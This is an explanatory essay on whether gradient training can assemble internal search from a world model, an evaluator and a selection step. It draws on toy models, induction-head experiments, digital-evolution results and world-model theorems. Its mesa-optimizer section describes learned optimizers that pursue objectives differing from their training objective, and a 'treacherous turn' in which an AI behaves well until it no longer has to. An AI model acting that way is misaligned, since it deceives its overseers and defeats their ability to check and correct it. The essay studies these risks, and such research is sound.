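# World model, evaluator and selection step: whether learned search needs all three at once

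## What internal search is and what its three parts do

Internal search is a computation inside a trained system, such as a neural network. It considers several possible actions or plans, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and selects the best option to act on. Chess programs have worked like this for decades, but programmers wrote their search by hand. A neural network's algorithm comes from training, and researchers disagree about how readily training would produce a search. Part of the doubt is that a search needs a world model to predict outcomes, an evaluator to score them, and a selection step to generate options and pick among them. According to one argument, none of these parts helps until the other two are present.

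### Training, policies and rewards

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that fix which output it gives for which input. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the standard recipe: define a cost function, also called a loss, that measures how badly the network does on a set of data, then tune the parameters to make it small. The usual tool is gradient descent. It computes the slope of the loss at the current parameters and takes a small step downhill:

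new θ = θ − η × slope

Here θ is a parameter and η is the step size. If the loss were θ² and θ were 3, the slope would be 6, and a step size of 0.1 would move θ to 2.4. Each step depends only on the slope at the current point, so gradient descent has no slope to follow toward a change that lowers the loss only in combination with later changes.

In reinforcement learning the system acts in an environment and gets back a number, the reward, after each action. Its policy is the mapping from what it observes to what it does, however it computes that mapping. A lookup table is a policy, and so is a program that searches for an hour before each move. Training aims to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

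G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 only the immediate reward counts. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives an example with γ at 0.99. A reward of 1 counts for 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the quicker route is worth slightly more.

The value of a state is the expected return from following a policy from that state onward. The return from now equals this step's reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the value of the next state already includes the rewards expected after it. A search that predicts only one step ahead can therefore account for consequences a hundred steps away, provided its value estimates are accurate.

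### The three parts

Call the current state s and the set of candidate actions C(s). A search then makes this choice:

the action a in C(s) that maximizes V(f(s, a))

The world model, f, takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. The evaluator, V, assigns a number to each predicted state. The selection step generates C(s), compares the numbers and selects the candidate to act on.

Control engineers have long used nearly the same expression. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in terms of costs. The controller picks the allowed action that minimizes the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate of all costs from the predicted next state onward. For simplicity, the formula above leaves out the immediate cost, which matters whenever some actions cost more than others. When an action's outcome depends on chance, the search averages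 V over the possible next states.

Deeper searches use the same parts. The candidates become sequences of actions, the world model runs once per action, and the evaluator scores the final state. In the scheme that Bertsekas describes, the controller then carries out only the first action, discards the rest of the plan and searches again from the new state. With three actions available at every step, there are 3 candidates at depth one and 59,049 at depth ten, so practical planners try only some of them, and how they generate those makes a large difference. *RP1*, the planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), learns how to improve a plan from its predicted outcome. It matched or beat the strongest existing planners with 9 runs of the world model per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest competitor.

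A cleaning robot can illustrate the three parts. Its battery is low, and it stands at a junction with three exits. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the charging dock and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.9, a place k steps from the dock has a value of 0.9^k.

| Action a | Predicted state f(s, a) | Steps from there to the dock | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Workshop | 6 | 0.53 |
| Ahead | Hall | 2 | 0.81 |
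| Right | Storeroom, whose door locks behind the robot | No way out | 0 |

The highest value is 0.81, so the robot goes ahead.

A robot with the stored rule "at this junction, go ahead" would do the same thing until somebody blocked the hall. Then, if the world model registers the obstacle, the search scores "ahead" at 0 and the robot goes left. The stored rule would send the robot into the obstacle until more training changed the rule. Murphy describes how engineers can deliberately turn planning into this kind of reactive policy, which they call amortizing it. Such a policy is the main rival explanation when a trained system appears to plan, because it can behave identically on familiar cases.

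### Taking the parts away

Suppose the robot loses its world model. It still has a value for the workshop, the hall and the storeroom, but nothing connects "ahead" with the hall or "right" with the storeroom. It can only find out where an exit leads by going through it, and one of the exits locks. (An evaluator that scores actions directly, without a predicted state in between, would get around this. Such evaluators exist, and they matter a good deal to the argument later on.)

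Without the evaluator, the predictions are all still correct, but the search has no basis for choosing among them. Picking one of the three at random gives an average value of 0.45, compared with 0.81 for the full search.

The selection step can fail in two places. If the comparison is missing, the robot has three scores but no way to use them to choose a move. If the generator is missing or poor, the world model and evaluator have no good candidates to assess. Suppose a fixed habit supplies "left" as the only candidate. The world model predicts the workshop, the evaluator gives it 0.53, and the robot goes left, as it would have with a score of 0.1. Real planners have this problem too. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave one planner the true dynamics of its environment instead of learned predictions. In 127 of its 139 failures on a block-pushing task, the planner never had a successful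 candidate to choose from.

All of these cases start with a finished search and break it, so they show that this search needs each part. They don't show whether a part would have been useful in a system that had never searched, which is the question that matters for gradual training.

The three parts are roles, and a trained network need not keep them in separate places. The same weights might both predict and score, or the network might generate candidates in a way that already favors good ones. An implementation is entangled if the same weights or activations perform two or more of the roles. In an entangled network, it may be unclear what removing the evaluator would mean.

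### Propose, promote, act

Other authors divide the process differently. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* has only a world model and a planner, and the planner also does the scoring. Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, names three steps. "Propose" generates candidates from the current state, "promote" weights them up or down, and "act" turns the weighted candidates into activity in the world. Propose is the first half of the selection step. Promote includes the evaluator and, if there is one, the world model. Act covers the second half of the selection step and also carries out the action.

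"Deliberation", Sourbut's word for the whole process, is much broader than internal search because it may not involve a world model. Natural selection counts as deliberation. Mutation proposes variants, and survival and reproduction promote some of them. Nothing predicts the result, because the variants actually live or die. Sourbut treats a foraging ant colony in the same way. Individual workers try out routes, and chemical trails draw more ants to the routes that led to good food, so no single ant has to compare routes.

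In this scheme, a reaction is a deliberation with only one candidate. Promotion then has no effect, because the only proposal goes through whatever its weight. The robot whose habit supplied only "left" was reacting, even though it had a working world model and evaluator. Sourbut also classes a single step of gradient descent as a reaction, because it computes one update and applies it. Many such steps can still do about as well as natural selection, which tries huge numbers of variants, because the gradient gives far better proposals than random mutation does. Likewise, the better a trained network's first proposal is, the less the network gains by comparing it with others.

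### Selection and control

A system can hit a target by comparing candidates or by steering with feedback. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) argues that people had confused themselves by calling both "optimization". A selection process can try an option, get a score for it and move on to the next. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output counts. A controller gets only one run, in which every action takes effect and changes what it can do afterwards.

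A tree search starts from the current state, branches on every available action, branches again on the actions available after each of those, and scores the states at the ends of the branches. It compares the paths before anything in the world has changed, then takes the first action on the best one. A thermostat, by contrast, is a controller that responds to the gap between a target and the current temperature. If it is set to 20 degrees, it switches the heating on when its sensor reads 18 and off when the reading passes 20, without comparing how the room would be with and without heating.

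One system can do both selection and control. A chess program is a controller because it plays a real game and cannot take back its moves, and it chooses each move by running a selection process. Demski also considers guided missiles, which may track the target with a simple model and steer by explicit formulae. Demski is unsure whether actual missiles work this way, but if they do, they have a world model and no search.

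Demski looks for a sharp line between selection and control and doesn't find one. Perfect feedback doesn't distinguish them, since a game-tree search often works with rough estimates and a thermostat with a perfect sensor would still be a controller. To identify internal search, it is enough to apply a narrower test of whether the system scores more than one candidate by predicted outcome before it acts.

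### Mesa-optimizers

Safety researchers took up the question largely through *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, regardless of how it behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

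Gradient descent meets this definition because it searches over parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the loss or reward it optimizes the base objective. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and its mesa-objective is the objective it uses in its search. In a system with the three parts above, the evaluator encodes that objective. The term "mesa-optimizer" applies when training produced the search, so a system is an optimizer by design if engineers wrote the search themselves and trained only the world model and the evaluator.

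Since no programmer specifies the mesa-objective, it can differ from the base objective without anyone noticing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors and trained in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training, so training could produce either objective. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, an agent with the second objective will navigate competently to the red objects instead of the doors.

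Demski objects that the definition leaves out strong controllers. A system could push hard toward a bad outcome using only feedback and heuristics, more like a very complicated thermostat than a chess program, so finding that it runs no search would not show that it is safe. Such a system would lack the explicit planning that Demski associates with a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it works out that it no longer has to.

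Whether training produces search matters because a system that searches can find effective actions in situations it never encountered in training. It will choose those actions by its own objective, even where that differs from the one its developers trained it on. Developers can worry less about this failure if training seldom produces search, but if training produces it easily, they need a way to find the evaluator inside the network and check what it scores highly.

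## The argument that no part helps until all are present

Removing any one part of the search left the robot guessing or following a habit. One could extend this into an argument about how a search first arises. If every part is useless without the others, a process that improves a network in small steps gains nothing by developing any one of them first.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

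- An internal search needs a world model, an evaluator and a selection step.
- Each of these improves performance only if the other two already work.
- Gradual training builds up and preserves only what improves performance at the time.
- So gradual training will rarely produce an internal search, even on tasks where a search would do very well.

We call this the irreducibility argument, after an older argument in biology with the same structure. The strong form given here is a reconstruction, because people who write about learned search have mostly made weaker claims along the same lines. The strong form is useful because it is definite enough to check.

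The 2019 paper that introduced mesa-optimizers comes closest to making this argument. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nearly all machine learning relies on local search, which moves from one network to a slightly different one that does better. Local search can miss an excellent algorithm if all the similar algorithms do badly. They call a mesa-optimizer "reachable" if there is a path to it that improves performance at more or less every step. They suggest that a significant portion of an optimization algorithm might have to be in place before performance improves at all.

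They hedge this with a "might", and some of their other considerations favor search. Suppose a task comes in N varieties, each of which needs its own policy. Training can spend P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of policies still in the running. A search that does x bits of optimization for itself costs f(x) to build, and whatever remains goes into tuning the network's responses, spread across the N varieties. Each variety then gets:

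(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, suppose P is 1,000 bits and a search uses 600 of them to add 20 bits to each variety. With 10 varieties, each gets 100 bits without the search and 60 with it. With 100 varieties, each gets 10 bits without the search and 24 with it. A defender of the irreducibility argument can accept all of this, because the dispute is about how training could reach the search. Gradient descent follows the slope from its current position and never compares the finished search with the finished set of tuned responses.

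In the online discussion of the paper, one researcher raised a related objection. Search generalizes well, the researcher wrote, only when a system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences, and it was "extremely unclear" that a mesa-optimizer could do all three well enough. This concerns how a finished search would perform in new situations, and it leaves open whether training could build one. A later essay by another writer starts from the premise that agency is too complex for evolution or gradient descent to develop from scratch, since both work incrementally. The essay then asks how the building blocks were useful at the intermediate stages. That question takes for granted that they were useful, which is exactly what the irreducibility argument denies. (The claim in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that search uses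 up compute and memory that a better policy could have used is a separate one, and it could hold even if search were easy to reach.)

The argument depends mainly on the claim that each part helps only in combination with the other two. Disabling a part of the robot's finished search couldn't establish this, because the part would have to have been useless for every purpose in every system that came before the search.

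### Three strengths multiplied together

A toy model makes the argument exact. Give the world model, the evaluator and the selection step a strength each, m, v and s, running from 0 for absent to 1 for fully working. Let performance depend on the product of the three:

L = ½(1 − mvs)²

The loss is ½ if any part is absent and 0 if all three work. The slope of the loss with respect to m is:

−(1 − mvs) × vs

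Gradient descent therefore raises m at a rate proportional to the product vs, which measures how well the other two parts already work. Likewise, it raises v at a rate proportional to ms, and s at a rate proportional to mv.

All three slopes are zero at the solution, where mvs = 1. Anywhere else, they are all zero only if vs, ms and mv are all zero, which requires at least two of the strengths to be zero. If only the world model is missing, vs is positive and gradient descent immediately starts building a world model. So even in a model designed to suit the argument, training gets completely stuck only when at least two parts are entirely absent.

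Networks start from random parameters, so a part is unlikely to start with a strength of exactly zero. Suppose each missing part starts at 0.01. If all three start there, each slope is about 0.0001 in size. If one part already works, the slope for each of the other two is about 0.01. If two work, the slope for the last one is about 1.

The table gives the time until mvs reaches one half, when the loss has fallen by three quarters. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, for very small steps. Parts that already work stay at 1.

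| Parts already working | Time if the rest start at 0.01 | Time if the rest start at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 999 |
| One | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Two | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With a step size of 0.01, 99 units is about 9,900 steps and 4.6 units is about 460. When no part works at the start, the three strengths take 50 units to rise from 0.01 to 0.02 and 49 more to complete the rest of their growth. Starting with one part ready shortens the wait by about 95 percent.

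The argument's main premise is built into the model, because a part can affect the loss only through the product. Some of the model's other assumptions also affect how widely its numbers apply.

One simplification is that each part is a single number. In practice, a world model has many pieces, some of which may also depend on one another. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied losses that depend on a product of k numbers. The slope for each number is proportional to the product of all the others, which tends to be tiny when k is large. Shamir proved that, from standard random starting values and under mild conditions on the loss, the number of steps grows exponentially with k. A nearly matching upper bound shows that this number is finite for any fixed k, including 3. But if the three parts of a search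 consist of thirty pieces that all need each other, learning them could take far too many steps for any real training run.

The model also assumes that every strength starts with the correct sign. Shamir gives an example in which two numbers should multiply to −1. If they start equal and positive, gradient descent shrinks both toward zero and never escapes. From random starting values, it escapes in a reasonable time.

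Finally, the toy model includes no alternative to search. Suppose a policy of stored responses already removes 90 percent of the error. Search can then remove an error of only 0.1 instead of 1, so the initial slopes are a tenth as steep, and training takes about ten times as long to remove half of the remaining error.

### Three interdependent parts in a real network

Training has produced at least one circuit that fits this argument. An induction head is a small circuit in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever came after it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial task that this circuit can solve. The loss stayed nearly flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

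The team first reproduced this shape in a toy model much like the one above, but with three vectors instead of three numbers. They then tested the explanation on the network by "clamping", or forcing one computation to give its ideal result from the start of training while the rest of the network learns as usual. They found three parts whose learning depended on one another. One tags each item with the item before it, one uses the tags to find a match, and one copies the answer to the output.

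The drop took about 200,000 training iterations with nothing clamped, and about 75,000 when the team supplied the tagging. When they supplied both the tagging and the matching, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell smoothly from the start, as it does in the toy when two parts are ready.

The network also learned the circuit without help, so mutual dependence among the three parts slowed training but didn't prevent it from putting them together. This result may not extend to learned search. The parts of an induction head are very small, and the task required the finished circuit throughout training. A world model good enough to plan with is much larger, so training may be less likely to find one by drifting along a plateau.

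### Irreducible complexity and co-option

In 1996 the biochemist Michael Behe called a biological system irreducibly complex if it has several well-matched parts and effectively stops working when it loses any one of them. He argued that natural selection could hardly build such a system through small, successive improvements, and took this as evidence for an intelligent designer. Biologists overwhelmingly reject the argument, and in 2005 a US court found that peer-reviewed research had refuted it. Neural networks develop through a different process from evolution and in much less time, so this doesn't settle anything about them. The biologists' replies are still useful here because they address whether a system that fails when it loses a part could have been built gradually.

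One reply is that a part can begin as an optional improvement. The geneticist Hermann Muller made this point decades before Behe. A new feature helps a little, later features come to rely on it, and eventually the organism cannot do without it. On this view, we should expect evolution to produce interlocking parts.

The other main reply is co-option, or exaptation, in which a part evolves for one job and later takes on another. Early feathered wings existed before any animal flew with them. *How Did the Archaellum Get Its Rotation?* reports that biologists believe the bacterial flagellum, a rotating tail that intelligent-design writers often cite, took its rotary mechanism from a family of ion channels that already rotated. *Evolution of an ancient protein function involved in organized multicellularity in animals* describes the stepwise evolution of a protein complex that lines up dividing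 cells with their neighbors. One component is a duplicate of an ancient enzyme that has a metabolic role in all living things, and older molecules with other functions then came to bind to it.

Some biologists doubt that co-option happens often. *Intelligent Design versus Evolution* quotes H. Allen Orr, an evolutionary biologist, who compares the wholesale recruitment of parts to hoping that half a car's transmission will help out in the airbag department. The article also notes that co-option can only use parts that already exist. Both worries apply to search. A network could develop a good world model for some other purpose, in a form that no evaluator in the network can use.

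### An experiment with and without intermediate rewards

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues reported in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* an experiment that reran evolution with the benefits of the early stages removed, which biologists can't do for the eye. The experiment used digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with random errors and compete for the energy they need to run. Each population started with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen instructions handled the copying, and the other 35 did nothing.

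A program earned extra energy by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The most complex, called EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 at every position where they agree. The only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the intermediate results. The simplest functions multiplied a program's energy by 2, and EQU multiplied it by 32.

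The team then varied which functions earned anything:

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row had plenty of chances to evolve EQU, trying an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded. The middle row covers 36 combinations of missing rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each. So evolving EQU required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

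In one population, the team took the first organism that could perform EQU and replaced its 60 instructions with blanks, one at a time. Replacing any of 35 of them destroyed the function. By Behe's removal test, EQU was irreducibly complex. Yet the organism's parent, which differed by a single mutation, couldn't perform EQU. Of the 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, and all but one of the newly evolved ones had appeared in earlier generations.

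In the same population, though, the mutation just before EQU appeared had knocked out a simpler function and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the team reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations depended on a harmful step like this. Barton and Zuidema (2003) explain why this is less surprising than it looks in *Evolution*, a commentary on the experiment. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s survives for about 1/s generations, and a second mutation may rescue it during that time. If the two mutations arise at rates μ₁ and μ₂, such pairs become established at a rate of roughly μ₁μ₂/s, compared with μ₁ for a single helpful mutation. With the experiment's rate of 0.0025 per instruction and a fitness loss of one half, pairs are about 200 times rarer than single mutations. Barton and Zuidema add that mutation rates in most real organisms are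 too low for this to happen often. Gradient descent doesn't make random jumps like these, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect training to produce search.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could grow out of simpler useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this, and that EQU never evolved without it. I'd be wary of taking

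 either half of this result by itself. The zero out of 50 is what the irreducibility argument predicts when only the finished function pays. The 23 out of 50 shows that a function can fail the removal test in 35 places and still evolve readily if simpler functions pay too. The team set those rewards by hand, though. In ordinary training nobody rewards a network for having half a search, so an early part has to improve performance on the task itself.

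### Partial credit in neural networks

Neural networks show a similar contrast. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, gave a network 30 inputs, each either +1 or −1. When the target was the product of the first ten inputs, the network learned nothing useful. They then changed the target to a sum:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

This function contains the same ten-way product, and the same network with the same settings learned it almost perfectly. The network learned the short terms first, then used them to learn the longer ones.

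Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a related result about long chains of lookups. Some of the lookup tables are in the input, and the network has to learn the others during training. A transformer needs only about log k layers to follow a chain of length k. But if the training data contain only full-length chains, a broad class of learning methods that can model gradient descent needs an amount of data or computation that grows exponentially with k. Adding shorter chains reduces that amount to a polynomial in k, even if training mixes all the lengths from the start. Animal trainers use a similar method called shaping. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, note that practicing the components of a complex task first can determine whether an animal learns it quickly, slowly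 or not at all.

Tasks that reward search often range from easy to hard. One maze might take two steps of lookahead and another twenty. This range should help a network deepen a search it already has. It does less to explain how the network first learned to search, since even a one-step search has a world model, an evaluator and a selection step.

### What the parts would have to do

In the toy model, search starts working much sooner if prediction is useful for something besides search. That use adds a separate term, ½(1 − m)², to the loss, so the world model improves from the beginning, whatever state the other two parts are in. The wait for a working search then falls from 99 units to under 6. If the evaluator also has a separate use, the wait falls to about 2.

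The argument therefore holds only if at least two of the three parts have no earlier use. If any two develop for other reasons, training has a strong gradient toward the third as soon as those two are in place and connected. An entangled network might have even less to assemble, because the same weights could do more than one of the jobs.

How easily training can reach a search then depends on whether the world model, evaluator and selection step each improve performance in some other role before any search exists, and whether each develops in a form that the others can use.

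## The world model: what prediction is good for without search

A world model can improve a system's performance before anything searches over it. Sometimes training rewards prediction directly. In other systems, prediction improves the features a policy relies on, generates practice experience, or substitutes for missing observations. All these uses weaken the irreducibility argument, but by different amounts, because only some leave the system with a model that a later search could run.

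### Prediction as the training objective

Language models are the simplest case. In the first stage of training, they learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Better prediction lowers the loss even if the model never chooses an action, as in the version of the toy model where prediction was useful on its own.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that this objective can teach several skills, depending on which facts come first in the text. Suppose a document records that a robot at a junction went left and arrived in the workshop. Predicting "workshop" from "junction" and "left" is forward prediction, which is what f does in a search. If the document mentions the workshop first, predicting "left" means working out which action led to a known result. Predicting "left" from the junction alone means imitating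 whoever chose the action, as a policy would.

Search requires predicting the results of actions, and models can't learn to do this from every kind of data. Zhu distinguishes models that learn from passive observation, such as video, from models that take an action as an input. A model trained on film of traffic might predict that a car will brake at a red light but be unable to predict what would happen if the driver accelerated. Text is more helpful because it contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences.

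### Prediction as an aid to training

Engineers also add prediction to networks whose main task is something else. The extra term in the loss is called an auxiliary loss. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a simple version for a network that estimates values. An encoder φ turns a state x and an action a into a list of features, and the rest of the network computes the value from those features. A small predictor p also tries to forecast the features one step later, and training reduces its squared error:

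|p(φ(xₜ, aₜ)) − φ(xₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)|²

To keep this error small, the encoder has to retain information about what happens next. The predictor never helps to choose an action, so deleting it after training would not change how the system acts. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a similar use of prediction in an earlier agent, UNREAL. Predicting rewards and the ends of episodes kept UNREAL's features from fitting the value estimates too narrowly.

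In the experiments, the loss above was crucial in some environments and harmful in others. The researchers suspect that it helps when rewards carry little information. The predictor would be a poor basis for search. Its target includes the current policy's next action, so running it for several steps would predict what that policy was already going to do.

A world model can also replace the real environment during training. The policy trains inside the model, where mistakes do no real damage, and afterwards acts without it. The model may run forward millions of times, but engineers run it from outside the policy. This gives engineers a good reason to build a world model, besides planning with it, but it gives us no reason to expect gradient descent to produce one inside the policy network.

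### Memory for what is out of sight

Missing observations do provide such a reason. When a system can't see everything relevant, the standard solution is a belief state, which *Belief Memory* (2026) describes as a probability distribution over the hidden states, given the observations so far.

Updating a belief state requires a transition model. Suppose the lights fail while the cleaning robot is in the hall. It tries twice to roll forward one square, and each attempt works 80 percent of the time. The robot should now believe that it has moved two squares with probability 0.64, one square with probability 0.32, and not at all with probability 0.04. To calculate this, it has to predict the results of the actions it took, but it doesn't compare them with alternatives, so it isn't searching.

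An early experiment tested whether this need alone could produce a predictor. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) let their agent see the real environment at each step only with a certain probability. Otherwise, it saw the output of a second network, which took the previous observation (real or generated) and the last action as inputs. The policy received no signal indicating whether an observation was real or generated. The team trained both networks on reward alone, so nothing penalized wrong predictions directly.

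In one task, the agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. It could still do this when it saw only 10 percent of the frames, and it succeeded about half the time at 5 percent. To find out what the second network had learned, the team trained a new policy entirely inside it, using it as a simulator, then moved that policy to the real task. With some of the networks from agents that had seen very few frames, the new policy learned to swing the pole up and balance it briefly. Agents that could see most of the frames didn't need a predictor and never developed one.

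The predictors were also incomplete. In another task, the agent had to collect apples and avoid fires on a grid. A typical network made reliable predictions only for moves down and to the right, which was enough for the task. A search that considered moving up would have used a bad prediction.

The experimenters designed the second network with the inputs and output of a world model, which helped training produce one. The network's internal design also mattered. A convolutional network, which applies the same rule at every position on the grid, learned recognizable transitions with 1,201 parameters. A fully connected network with 10,650 parameters learned something the experimenters couldn't interpret, yet its agent scored almost as well. Freeman and colleagues compare it to an ordinary memory whose contents the policy had learned to use. So the need for memory can produce a predictor, but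 it can also produce useful features that a search couldn't run forward.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with poor memory must lose at least a certain fraction of its possible success. The agent bets on what it will observe if it carries out a given series of actions. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but a certain event has a 75 percent chance of happening after one and a 25 percent chance after the other. An agent that remembers the difference can win 75 percent of these bets. An agent whose memory treats the histories as identical wins 50 percent on average, however it bets, so it loses a third of the success it could have had. Nayebi calls this fraction the agent's regret. If such cases make up 30 percent of the tests, the agent's overall regret is at least 10 percent, and any agent that does better must tell some of the histories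 apart. The proof doesn't require it to remember anything the tests don't cover.

### Environments that reward modeling

The essay that asks how the building blocks of agency were useful at intermediate stages proposes a general condition for when a world model is useful. Suppose a system stores a limited number of situations, each with a good response, and handles a new situation by adapting the response from the most similar stored one. This works if the two situations are similar enough for the response to carry over. A world model becomes necessary when the average distance to the nearest stored situation is greater than the distance over which responses carry over. A robot that always works in the same building could store a response for every junction, but one sent to a different building each day would have to work out where it was and what was around it.

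The writer admits that the formulas behind this condition are too unwieldy to apply in practice, and is also reluctant to infer from it that a system in such an environment runs a search. Finding the best action is by definition a search problem, but the system might get from its model to an action in some other way, much as a calculator applies a formula. The writer concludes that the conditions that would make search necessary need further work.

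A follow-up by the same writer, *Convergence Towards World-Models*, describes how a system could use a model without planning. A simple rule that responds to raw observations can work when an action affects the reward almost immediately. When the reward is many steps away, more variables can interfere and the right action depends on all of them, so a rule that responds to a model of the surroundings has an advantage. A chess grandmaster, for example, might recognize a pattern in the opponent's past and likely future moves, then play a memorized reply. The reply depends on a prediction, but the grandmaster hasn't compared any moves. On this account, planning is another kind of rule that can use the model, and it may develop after many simpler ones.

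If this is right, a search can start before its world model is ready. But the only support is a toy setting with no experiments, and the writer assumes that the system can already tell which of its rules deserve credit for a reward. The writer also expects systems to learn as many regularities as they can, since they don't know in advance which ones affect the reward. Freeman and colleagues' predictors learned much less, though.

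### Recovering a world model from a policy

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have information about how its environment works, and that an outsider can recover that information from the agent's choices.

The environment in the theorem has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. Every state must be reachable from every other, which rules out a storeroom that locks behind the robot. The agent sees the full state and doesn't randomize. Its policy takes a goal and the history so far as input. A goal may be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

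The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy the regret condition:

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

With δ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 72 percent of the time at a goal that the best policy achieves 80 percent of the time.

The recovery procedure gives the agent either-or goals and records which option it chooses. Suppose the robot reaches the hall with an unknown probability p when it tries to go ahead from the junction. Its goal is to try this ten times, returning after each attempt, and to reach the hall either at most r times or more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of these options.

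If p is 0.7, the robot has a 65 percent chance of reaching the hall more than 6 times in 10 attempts, so a perfect agent chooses "more than" when r is 6. The robot has a 62 percent chance of reaching the hall at most 7 times, so the agent switches to "at most" when r is 7. An observer who sees the agent switch at 7 can infer that p is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 attempts, a switch at 70 would put p between 0.694 and 0.704.

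An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most:

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with p = 0.5, the maximum error is:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Goal depth matters more than reliability here. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate must still have accurate information if it can do so on very deep goals. Rare events are an exception because the error bound can exceed the event's probability. If p is 0.01, the bound at depth 101 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

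The formula gives no useful bound at depth 1 because, as Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem, nobody can recover even a rough estimate of the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes. The robot can choose the exit most likely to lead straight to the hall without knowing how likely any exit is to work.

The team tried the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret condition. The average error of the recovered probabilities still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the depth at which the agent kept its average regret low.

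These results suggest that world knowledge can develop gradually. The required accuracy rises smoothly with the depth of the goals and the agent's success rate, so there is no threshold below which partial knowledge is useless.

### Randomized agents and hidden states

Two of the theorem's assumptions exclude many real agents, which often randomize their actions and seldom observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

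For a randomized agent, the observer looks at which option the agent chooses more often. This works only if δ is below ½, because an agent that flips a coin between two options succeeds at least half as often as one that always picks the better option, yet the observer learns nothing from its choices. Below that limit, the error still shrinks like 1/√n, although the bound is looser. Cifuentes also shows that for agents that don't randomize, goals with two alternative sequences are enough. The original proof used goals whose number of alternatives grows exponentially with depth.

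The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which then has no way of knowing where it is. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required attempts, and no strategy does better. Only the opening bet matters, and for that the agent needs to know p. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, an agent in a world where everything looked alike could be perfect without knowing any transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

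Nayebi's bets, by contrast, are about observations. When states are hidden, an agent needs a predictive memory to achieve low regret on those bets, but an observer can't in general recover the underlying transition probabilities. The two results are compatible because an agent has to know about the true states only if its goals depend on them.

### Information and a model that runs

A search must be able to call its world model while choosing an action. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a world model, but they say explicitly that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan.

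Suppose someone who knows the environment perfectly fills a lookup table with the best action for every history and every goal up to depth n. The table satisfies the regret condition, so the recovery procedure works on it. But no part of the table takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The observer obtains p by trying many goals and finding where the entries change, a calculation the table never performs. If training then added an evaluator, it would have no predicted states to score.

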